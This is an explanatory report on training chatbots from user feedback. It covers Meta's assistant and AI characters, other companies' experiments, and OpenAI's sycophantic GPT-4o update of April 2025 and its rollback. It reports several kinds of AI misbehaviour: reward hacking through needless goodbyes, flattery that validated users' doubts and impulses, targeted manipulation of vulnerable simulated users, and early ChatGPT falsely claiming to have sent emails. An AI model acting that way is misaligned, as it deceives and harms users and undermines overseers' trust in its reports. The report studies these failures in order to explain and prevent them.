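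The aggressive version also began saying goodbye for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, the model wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye each time. In another comparison, a high-scoring reply to a user's greeting said it had been nice chatting. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, since people often send one as they leave. The classifier had learned this pattern correctly, but saying goodbye doesn't improve the conversation before it.

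The word "bye" accounts for little of the increase in hearts. If messages with "bye" earn hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72 to 2.8 percent would increase hearts by only about 2 percent. But both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which is a subtler way of ending a conversation.

The A/B test counted hearts per message, so shorter conversations could raise the measured rate without pleasing anyone more. Suppose 1,000 conversations of ten messages each produce ten hearts, all sent as users leave, for a rate of 0.1 percent. If the model ends each conversation after eight messages and the same ten people send hearts, the rate rises by 25 percent, to 0.125 percent. Counting hearts per user would separate this effect from a real rise in satisfaction.

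Han and colleagues saw visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version and considered the moderate one a healthy balance. But the moderate version's use of "bye" had nearly tripled, so the two differed in degree. The problem may have been made worse because each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts. A needless goodbye could earn a high love score without losing any helpfulness reward on that prompt. The researchers suggest rewarding a high love score only when the answer also scores high on helpfulness.

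### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta trained its AI characters using annotators' preferences as the main reward and gave user reactions a smaller role. Its system, CharacterFlywheel, produced 15 versions of a chat model built on Llama 3.1, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight between August 2024 and March 2025. For each version, Meta collected recent conversations, had annotators judge which replies were more engaging, retrained the reward models and then trained the chat model.

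Nie and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict five things a user might do after a reply: continue the conversation within ten minutes, send a heart, click thumbs-up, click thumbs-down or write feedback. They used only the predictions for continuing and thumbs-up, and dropped the heart, which the Meta AI team had preferred.

After launch, each new version went through a seven-day A/B test, typically with a tenth of traffic in each group. The table shows the changes in breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much active users used them). It also shows how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old one's, with separate columns for conversations held by Meta's own testers and conversations from the public.

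| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, internal conversations | Win rate, user conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

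Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight deployed versions raised both the breadth and depth of engagement. In their detailed results, seven versions raised breadth and seven raised depth, but only six raised both, because version 8's breadth fell slightly. Five of the gains in breadth and five of the gains in depth were statistically significant. This is still a good record for a product that changed every month or so.

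Some of the improvement came from new features instead of better replies. Version 9 let users request pictures, and the team measured a 1.7 percent gain in breadth over a text-only model, about equal to that version's total gain. In version 10, the model began sending pictures unasked, which the team calls the main source of that version's gain.

Engagement tests also miss abilities that people rarely use in such a product. Version 7 solved 50.5 percent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, while the Llama model it was built from solved 68.0 percent. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, version 7 scored 66.6 percent and the Llama model 86.0 percent. By version 14, the mathematics score had partly recovered to 58.7 percent, but the programming score had fallen further to 55.8 percent.

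Other qualities improved along with engagement. The share of test replies in which characters broke their creators' instructions fell from 26.6 percent in version 2 to 5.8 percent in version 8. Annotators had labeled such violations and rewritten the replies, so this improvement did not come from pursuing engagement alone.

### Version 12

Before version 12's live test, the reward model rated its replies above the previous version's in 70.7 percent of user conversations, the highest figure of any release. But in the test, engagement depth fell by 2.9 percent, a drop just large enough to be statistically significant, and breadth didn't change.

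Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to over-optimization. There had been a warning sign when the win rate in internal conversations fell to 43.7 percent, meaning the reward model usually scored the old version higher there. That reward model was trained on paid annotators' preferences, so relying on labelers did not prevent the problem.

Afterward the team set a limit of 65 percent on the win rate, with 60 percent as the ideal, and began to treat a large gap between the internal and user win rates as a danger sign. They report that versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits and did well. But version 14 exceeded the limit, with a win rate of 68.1 percent in user conversations, and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded 65 percent, with excellent results.

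The gap between the two win rates fits the results better. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version, so a developer who had watched the gap would have stopped version 12 but not versions 11 and 14. However, this rule is drawn from one failure and may not hold for the next.

The win rates were also weak predictors of engagement. Across the eight releases, the win rate in user conversations had a correlation of about 0.1 with the change in depth and about 0.5 with the change in breadth. Eight releases are too few to distinguish even the 0.5 from chance. The Meta AI team's correlation of 0.95 was for an easier task, because its classifier had learned to predict the same reaction that the live test counted.

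### Ranking answers instead of rewarding them

The classifiers of user reactions looked promising at first. In a small study, the ones that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or click thumbs-up ranked model versions much as the annotators' reward model did. Nie and colleagues still decided against using the classifiers as rewards in reinforcement learning, citing version 12's failure and the biases described earlier, such as users' habit of clicking thumbs-up on a friendly farewell.

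Meta instead used the classifiers to help rank candidate replies. In this step, called rejection sampling, the scoring system selects the best of several replies to a recent prompt and discards it if its score is below a threshold. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the chat model on the remaining replies, so users' reactions still influence its weights.

Ranking limits the damage a flawed score can do. If a model writes four replies and the system picks one, a phrase that appears in 1 percent of replies can reach at most 4 percent, even if replies containing it always score highest. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection on a model already changed by earlier rounds. After two full rounds the limit would be 16 percent, and after four there would be practically no limit. The Meta AI team also picked the best of four answers, but its training ran for about 10,000 steps.

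The two teams agree that classifiers of user reactions can help compare models and are risky as training targets, but they set different limits on using them in training. Han and colleagues accepted the classifier as a reward if its weight was small. The results of their moderate version support that choice if a 9.7 percent rise in hearts outweighs a slight loss of helpfulness and more frequent goodbyes, but the A/B test couldn't show whether it does.

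### Experience at other companies

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, had tried ranking replies before either Meta report appeared. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes training small reward models on what users did after a reply. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app showed the one with the highest score, which left the chatbot's weights unchanged.

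In a 30-day test, the company gave separate groups of new users chatbots with reward models that predicted different events. The changes below are relative to a chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
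| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing users back. The figures for returning users have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points, but the contrast is large. A company that measured only conversation length would have chosen the wrong reward model for its commercial goal.

An experiment by researchers at Meta and New York University suggests why user reactions were hard to train on. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on conversations with Meta's BlenderBot 3 and used them to choose among 20 candidate replies. Choosing the replies that users were predicted to be most likely to answer raised the share of controversial replies from 17 to 24.5 percent and of unfriendly ones from 9 to 12.5 percent, perhaps because people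 often respond when provoked. Crowdworkers did not prefer these replies to the original chatbot's.

Choosing replies likely to get a joyful response of at least five words halved the share of controversial replies, to 8.5 percent, and crowdworkers significantly preferred the results. The conversations and the selection method were the same, so whether the chatbot got better or worse depended on how the signal was defined. However, a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects.

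Time spent and return visits also diverged in a more recent three-week deployment with about 6,700 users in each group, reported in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). The trained model improved retention at all four intervals measured, but the time each person spent in conversation stayed the same.

Users' clicks can be easier to learn from in products other than chatbots. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, emails each post to about 600 people on average, so it can send the same email with two different subject lines and see which gets more clicks. This produces direct comparisons, like those from paid labelers, without asking anyone to read both versions. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Let AI Entertain You*, trained a reward model on such comparisons and used it to choose between a subject line written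 by ChatGPT and the first words of the post. Visits rose by 1 percent and weekly active users by 0.4 percent. ChatGPT's subject lines alone had brought no significant improvement, even with carefully written prompts.

MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, reached much the same conclusion as Meta's character team. Its *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* warns that models trained directly on likes, conversation length or session time tend to learn clickbait-like patterns or give everyone the same average replies. The company gives no measurements of these failures. It now collects reactions from paid annotators who use the live product as customers would, filters out signals that favor poor writing, and stops training when replies become less varied. In its experience, over-optimization often begins by the second pass through the data.

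### Engagement and benefit

None of these live tests measured whether users were better off. Meta counted heart reactions for its assistant and activity for its characters, and the other companies counted visits, clicks and time spent.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of social chatbots over time and found that sustained, more intensive use was associated with slightly lower well-being later. Use at the start of the study had no significant direct association with later well-being. The researchers accounted for earlier well-being, but people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to chatbots more, so the study doesn't show that the chatbots caused the decline. It still gives companies a reason not to treat rising use as evidence that users benefit.

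Averages can also hide harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes models trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave better feedback when manipulated. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Simulated users may be easier to tell apart than real ones. But if a deployed model did the same and doubled the thumbs-ups from those 2 percent, total thumbs-ups would rise by about 2 percent, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test.

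## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to all ChatGPT users. The new version was trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI published a short postmortem on April 29 and a longer one on May 2. Later reporting described some of what happened inside the company.

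### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. The first postmortem, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explains that the company wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did little to announce it.

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and complaints began right away. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a user who pitched the chatbot a joke business, a café serving soggy cereal, and got an encouraging answer about its potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

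OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring usage and feedback. On Sunday, April 27, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", CTV News reported. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation. Willison (2025) published leaked copies of both versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The change replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid flattery. OpenAI later said the old wording hadn't caused the problem, and other observers reported that that wording was much older than the update.

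The new prompt was a stopgap. Changing a prompt is quick because the weights stay the same, but it affects the answers less than post-training does. On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, Altman announced on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it was still somewhat sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March and was one of the updates Altman had called sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A rollback replaces all of a model's weights, so the company couldn't remove the flattery and keep the improvements without more training.

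### How a modest reward can change the winning answer

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't disclose what the primary reward measures or each signal's weight.

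A weighted sum shows how this could happen. All the numbers here are invented. A user plans to spend their savings on opening a café and asks what the model thinks. A candid answer points out the risks and suggests trying a market stall first, and a flattering answer calls the plan brilliant. Three reward signals score the two answers:

| Reward signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
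| Primary | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Thumbs ratings | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Matching the user's tone | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The total reward is

$$r = w_1\, r_{\text{primary}} + w_2\, r_{\text{thumbs}} + w_3\, r_{\text{tone}}$$

where the weights add up to 1, so any new signal takes weight away from the primary one. The last column below uses the formula for the best possible policy, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives the two answers equally often.

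| Weights | Candid answer's total | Flattering answer's total | Flattering answer's share under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary 100% | 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.2% |
| Primary 80%, tone 20% | 1.76 | 1.36 | 1.8% |
| Primary 80%, thumbs 20% | 1.64 | 1.48 | 17% |
| Primary 60%, thumbs 20%, tone 20% | 1.40 | 1.44 | 60% |

The candid answer still scores higher when the developer adds either new signal alone, but it scores lower when the developer adds both. OpenAI similarly reported that each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. The thumbs reward has a large effect despite having only a fifth of the weight, because it separates the two answers by 1.6 points, while the primary reward separates them by only 0.6. Adding the thumbs reward alone raises the flattering answer's share from 0.2 to 17 percent, even though the candid answer still scores higher.

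Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that over-optimization made the problem worse. He infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict single thumbs ratings, and that this model was too easy to exploit. He thinks reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimizes the simplest one. Meta's results don't support so strong a claim, since giving love reactions a small weight barely reduced its assistant's helpfulness, but the model did learn to say goodbye as an easy way to earn those reactions.

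OpenAI also found that memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert points out that such features are very hard to test, because the developer would have to invent users with realistic histories and could never cover them all.

### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI checked new models in four main ways. It scored their answers to fixed sets of prompts (offline evaluations), ran separate safety evaluations, had experts try each model by hand, and gave each model to a small share of users in an A/B test.

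The offline evaluations generally looked good, but no evaluation used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, whereas a sycophantic model can harm someone who asks for advice in good faith. OpenAI had recognized the risk. It had already instructed its models not to flatter users in its Model Spec, a public document on how they should behave. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

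The A/B test helped select the sycophantic model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees told them that one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. HH became the April update.

An A/B test can catch a reward model that is bad at predicting what users like, because a policy that exploits the model's mistakes will disappoint real users, as version 12 of Meta's characters did. But if the reward model predicts users' approval correctly and users approve of the wrong answers, the test will miss the problem, because it also relies on users' approval.

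Suppose an update makes answers less accurate, which loses one thumbs-up per 1,000 answers, and more flattering, which adds three. However many users take part, an A/B test would show only the net gain of two per 1,000, not that it came from flattery and hid a loss of accuracy. The company would need a measure that doesn't depend on users' approval, such as how often the model points out the flaws in a series of bad business plans.

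OpenAI's test used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These measures are not fully independent, because the same users supply all of them. Cheng and colleagues found that when a model takes the user's side, both ratings and willingness to return can rise.

The expert testers noticed that something was wrong, but accounts differ on how clearly they said so. According to OpenAI, some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team found HH too eager to continue conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

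OpenAI released the model anyway because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The decision was understandable if the warnings were as vague as OpenAI describes. Lambert notes that new models often seem odd in ways that testers struggle to identify, and that OpenAI was probably weighing the testers' unease against hundreds of other measurements. The decision is harder to defend if the team had already identified the problem, since the company's own rules prohibited the behavior and no other check tested for it.

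The public noticed the sycophancy within a day, though the A/B test had missed it. One reason may be that people posted the chatbot's answers online, where people who weren't being flattered could judge them. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argues that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, especially if that person is the user. The critics were an unrepresentative group, so their complaints don't show that most users disliked the update.

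### How far the thumbs reward was to blame

OpenAI's explanation is tentative. The company called its analysis an "early assessment", wrote that each of several changes "may have played a part", and judged that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite. They write that OpenAI's teams examined HH and traced the problem to training that had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. Their investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, but they don't describe the analysis behind this finding.

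A direct test would be to repeat the training without the thumbs reward and compare the two models. OpenAI has published no such comparison, so the thumbs reward is a plausible contributor, but nobody outside the company can estimate how much it contributed.

The March version was already sycophantic, and OpenAI says it added the thumbs reward in the April update, which is evidence that the new reward wasn't the only cause. User feedback may still have influenced the March version in another way, because the first postmortem mentions thumbs ratings as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models. The company didn't explain how the new reward differed from that earlier use.

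Some people in the AI industry suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose to keep people using it. Lambert disagrees, writing that the people who train models' behavior at the leading companies aren't thinking about retention. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that by April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for ChatGPT's managers. Both accounts can be true, because a company can favor flattery without anyone intending it if one group trains several candidate models and another chooses the one that brings the most people back.

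### What OpenAI changed afterward

In the second postmortem, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good;
- test for sycophancy before each launch, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests generally;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let volunteers try some models before release;
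- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The best evidence that OpenAI followed through concerns the sycophancy tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, says the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. In the café example, this would add a term that lowers the flattering answer's total. On an offline test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model that replaced it scored 0.052. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, OpenAI found that sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users.

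The A/B measurement closes the gap that let the April update through, because it covers the answers as well as users' reactions to them. But if OpenAI used the same grader for training and testing, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader detects, and the measurement would miss any others.

OpenAI has reported similar checks for later releases. *GPT-5.5 Instant* describes a review of answers during live experiments that found no increase in undesirable responses involving emotional reliance, self-harm or mental health. The company still planned to investigate differences between its offline and online results. It has also documented some smaller updates. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August 15 and October 3 versions of ChatGPT's default model, and *GPT-5.6 August Updates* gives safety evaluations for another incremental release. It is harder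 for outsiders to judge whether testers' objections now carry more weight, because a launch they stopped might never become public.

OpenAI also promised in April to revise how it collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It didn't say whether it would drop the thumbs reward. In its August post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent and clicks than about whether users had done what they came for, though it still tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are a slower signal than a thumbs-up, but HH had done well on daily returns too.

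OpenAI also found a new use for user preferences in GPT-5, where a router chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include which answers users prefer and when they switch models. This is a narrower use of feedback than the April reward, because it affects which model answers without changing either model's weights.

OpenAI remained under commercial pressure to keep its chatbot agreeable. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and the company soon made it warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question". It said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, though Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* noted that OpenAI hadn't explained how such praise differed from flattery. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying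 memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o when it introduced GPT-5, but kept the older model available until February 2026. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when it left ChatGPT. In June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and on how it keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

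## How long one round of improvement took

OpenAI rolled out the flawed GPT-4o update in two days and withdrew it in about one, but preparing such an update takes much longer. A round of improvement begins when a developer decides what to ask people about the current model and ends when users get a new one. Where companies have published dates, new versions of a chat model usually came one to three months apart. Training computation needed only a few days of each round.

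### Hiring and instructing labelers

Getting comparisons was the longest step for a developer without its own labelers. Lambert describes how developers buy them from labeling companies. At the height of demand, these companies were short of workers and favored large or famous customers, so a newcomer could wait to get started. The developer and the company then had to agree on instructions, which were long documents full of special cases. Developers had to book people for mathematics or coding tasks weeks ahead.

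A small contract, worth about $500,000, typically runs for six weeks, with a delivery every week. The first weeks are mostly for calibration, and the developer expects to throw out more of the early data than of the later data. The developer hopes the comparisons will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week.

This schedule is hard to change. Labeling companies plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a developer that expects a better model next month can't always postpone the labeling until then. A team whose training software isn't ready may spend the last weeks of its contract paying for comparisons between answers from a model it doesn't trust. Those comparisons go out of date before the team can use them.

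Meta's much larger labeling operation for Llama 2 also took time to build up. *Llama 2* lists 14 weekly batches, the first with 5,561 comparisons and the last with 249,356. Only a fifth of the 1.4 million comparisons came from the first seven weeks. Meta was adding annotators throughout, and they worked faster as they gained experience.

### Training the models

Each run of reinforcement learning took one to two days. Han and colleagues report this range for Meta's assistant, which was trained on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. The largest Llama 2 model needed 200 to 400 steps of PPO at about 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours.

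Such speeds depend on good engineering. The way Meta first split Llama 2 across its machines made generation about 20 times slower. The team largely fixed this by assembling all the weights on each machine before generating answers.

Meta didn't report how long its reward models took to train, but a rough estimate is possible. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons contain two answers each, and an answer with the conversation before it averages about 800 tokens, so one pass through the data covers about 2.3 billion tokens. For a reward model with 70 billion weights, on 256 H100s that each perform 400 trillion operations per second, the time is

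$$\frac{6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (2.3 \times 10^{9})}{256 \times (4 \times 10^{14})} \approx 9{,}400 \text{ seconds}$$

or a little over two and a half hours. If the chips ran at a tenth of that speed, training would still take only about a day.

### Testing and releasing the result

To test models quickly, the Llama 2 team used its reward models to choose among candidates and saved human evaluation for major versions. It also had both the new model and the previous one write answers for the next batch of comparisons, so the annotators' choices showed which model was better without extra annotation work.

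Safety testing was harder to speed up. More than 350 people took part in red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful answers. They repeated it over several months as new versions appeared. For the smallest model, successful attacks per tester fell from 1.8 to 0.45 an hour. The testing delayed the model but also improved it, because Meta fed the results back into training.

The A/B test came next. Nie and colleagues ran each test of Meta's AI characters for seven days. Including more users would have given them enough messages sooner, but one of their two main measures was how regularly people used the characters, which a one-day test can't show.

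OpenAI describes a similar sequence for ChatGPT, with offline evaluations, hands-on testing, safety checks and a small A/B test, but doesn't say how long they took. The rollout in April 2025 began on a Thursday and finished the next day.

### Adding up the days

The table combines these figures into two hypothetical rounds. In the first, the developer has to arrange a new labeling contract. In the second, it already has trained labelers and settled guidelines, and needs only one weekly batch.

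| Step | Days with a new contract | Days with a standing team | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on guidelines | 14 | 0 | Assumption |
| Collecting comparisons | 42 | 7 | Lambert; *Llama 2* |
| Training the reward model | 1 | 1 | Estimate above, rounded up |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 2 | Han and colleagues |
| Offline and safety evaluation | 14 | 7 | Assumption |
| A/B test | 7 | 7 | Nie and colleagues |
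| Rollout | 2 | 2 | OpenAI |
| Total | 82 | 26 | |

If the training computation took no time, the first round would shrink from 82 days to 79 and the second from 26 to 23. So faster chips alone would have made little difference to a developer that trained once per round.

Many developers train more than once, either because the first attempt disappoints or because they want to compare several recipes. With enough chips, they can run the attempts side by side. If a team with standing labelers had to run five attempts one after another, its round would take 38 days, including 15 days of computation.

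The time from a user's click to a better model also includes the wait for data collection to end. Suppose a company releases a version every five weeks and needs 19 days after data collection ends to train, test and roll it out. A click just before the cutoff affects the product 19 days later, while a click just after it takes 54 days. The average delay is about five weeks.

### How often new versions appeared

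Companies trained new versions more often than they released them, so the two intervals need separate columns.

| Project | Internal rounds | Public releases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 experiment | Roughly weekly | Not part of the experiment |
| Llama 2 | Five RLHF versions, from 14 weekly batches | After the last version |
| Llama 3 | Six rounds | After the last round |
| Meta's AI characters | Seven versions in about seven months before launch | Eight in the next eight or nine months |
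| GPT-4 | Several months of fine-tuning | About seven months after pretraining ended |
| GPT-4o | Many candidates for each release | Five major updates in about a year |

If Meta spaced the five Llama 2 versions evenly over its 14 batches, it trained a new one about every three weeks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training for the next generation, each with new comparisons and new fine-tuning examples. Each round also involved work on the data. In the early rounds, the team found too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies in its mostly model-written training examples and had to write rules to remove or rebalance them.

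Meta's AI characters went through 15 versions in about 15 months, but only the last eight were public releases. The batches of comparisons used to train the late-2024 reward models came 25, 31 and 41 days apart, close to the 26-day round in the table.

At that pace, a mistake can last for months. Emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12 of the characters, and Nie and colleagues brought it back down over versions 13 to 15 by changing the annotation guidelines and the training data.

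OpenAI's five major GPT-4o updates came about ten weeks apart on average. Each update often combined many small changes, so one public update could represent a lot of internal work.

The first release of a new model could take longer still. John Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. He said the first fine-tuned versions sometimes gave amazing answers but also made things up and occasionally produced "pretty unhinged outputs". OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months later, in March 2023. During that time the company was also merging its instruction-following data with data from a separate chat project, so not all of the seven months went to repeating one process.

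By the time of the 2024 interview, the current GPT-4 scored about 100 points higher than the original on the Elo scale, a chess rating system also used to rank chatbots. A 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of comparisons, since $1/(1+10^{-100/400}) \approx 0.64$. Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training, including more rounds of deploying the model and collecting new data.

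### Whether weak user signals set the pace

Improvement could be slow even when a company didn't rely on weak signals from users. Meta used no data from its own users to fine-tune Llama 2, but the whole process still took several months. That included 14 weeks spent collecting over a million comparisons from annotators who followed Meta's instructions.

Before the public launch of its AI characters, when feedback came from testers and a few small trials, Meta produced about one version a month. After the launch, it had millions of real conversations to learn from, and the pace stayed about the same or slowed slightly. But the launch also brought a week-long A/B test for every version and a much larger audience to protect from mistakes, which may have offset any time the extra data saved.

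Recommendation systems can learn quickly from signals with some of the same weaknesses. In late 2022, Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream* reported that most machine-learning services still trained on user interactions in batches. Monolith, a recommendation system from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was an exception. It trained on users' actions as they came in and regularly copied the updated weights to the servers that made recommendations. ByteDance also had to deal with delayed reactions and far more negative examples than positive ones, so those problems don't by themselves rule out fast updates.

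User feedback measures what a recommender's developer wants better than what a chatbot's developer wants. ByteDance wants people to watch or buy what it recommends, and users' actions record whether they did. A chatbot's developer wants correct and safe answers, which a thumbs-up measures poorly. Mistakes can also be more serious in a chatbot, because a bad answer about medication can do real harm, while users can usually just swipe past a bad recommendation.

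A large service could also collect enough reactions quickly. A chatbot that handles 10 million messages a day would need about ten days to gather the 100,000 love reactions that Han and colleagues used. But developers still needed labelers and careful testing because they couldn't fully trust those reactions.

Weak signals therefore probably slowed improvement indirectly. If clicks had been as informative as labelers' comparisons, the developer with a new contract could have saved the 56 days it spent on guidelines and labeling, but it would still have needed 26 days for training, testing and rollout. The developer with a standing team would have saved only 7 of its 26 days. Better signals might also have justified shorter tests, but no company has tried this with a general chatbot and published the result.

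### Other reasons for slow rounds

Labeling logistics clearly slowed developers that were starting out, as Lambert's contracts and Llama 2's small early batches show, but they matter less once a workforce is in place. In 2022, Anthropic already had crowdworkers and didn't have to release each new policy, so it could collect comparisons and train a policy roughly every week. The extra weeks in Meta's public schedule probably went mostly to testing and release, though the two projects differed in many other ways.

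Safety review held up at least one release. Meta trained Llama 2 in four sizes by much the same methods. In July 2023 it released three of them but held back the version with 34 billion weights because it hadn't had time to red-team that version sufficiently. All four were trained with the same kind of feedback, so weak signals can't explain why Meta held one back. This is one case, and it concerns a first release, not an update to a live product.

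Replacing the model on the servers took little time by comparison. OpenAI's April 2025 rollback took about a day, even though the company paced it to keep the service stable. A full improvement cycle for a narrower model in Cursor, a coding tool, later took only hours, including deployment.

Customers' wish for stable behavior could plausibly have slowed releases, but there is little direct evidence that it did. A business that has written its prompts for one version has to test them again when the model changes. But neither OpenAI's account of its updates nor Nie and colleagues' report mentions delaying a release for this reason. A company can also keep an old version available, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o after GPT-5 came out.

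The wait for a new base model better explains the gaps between generations than the gaps between updates. Schulman said that training and preparing a new generation takes a while, but OpenAI updated GPT-4o five times in the meantime. Developers can also begin labeling before the base model is finished. During Llama 3's pretraining, Meta copied the model, trained the copy further on mostly non-English text, and used it to collect non-English annotations until pretraining ended.

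The number of skilled staff may also have limited how many rounds a company could run. Schulman called post-training "a very complex operation" that depends on experienced people and on knowledge that is hard to pass on. Every project described here needed such people, so comparing the projects can't show how much they mattered.

The published cases rule out server changes as a main cause of delay. They also rule out computation, unless a team had to train many times in succession. Labeling and safety testing each delayed a real project. OpenAI hasn't published when each candidate model entered and left each stage, so the cases don't show how much of the ten weeks between GPT-4o updates was due to testing, work on the data or a deliberate choice to release less often.

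### Faster fixes

Developers could respond to urgent problems without a full round. OpenAI, for example, edited the system prompt the night before it began the April 2025 rollback. Meta ran automatic filters that blocked unsafe messages to and from its AI characters, and a company can adjust such filters without retraining the chat model.

Some fixes needed training but very little data. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a car, which they couldn't do. Schulman recalled that about 30 examples of the model explaining its limits largely solved the problem, even for abilities the examples didn't cover. Nie and colleagues used DPO on a small set of comparisons to patch urgent safety or style problems.

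System-prompt edits work only as well as the model follows them. When Meta gave early versions of Llama 2 a persona or hobby at the start of a conversation, the models could still refer to that detail on the second turn, but only 10 percent of the time by the fourth and never by the sixth. After Meta trained the model on conversations in which its answers kept to the opening instruction, it could refer to the detail every time through at least 20 turns.

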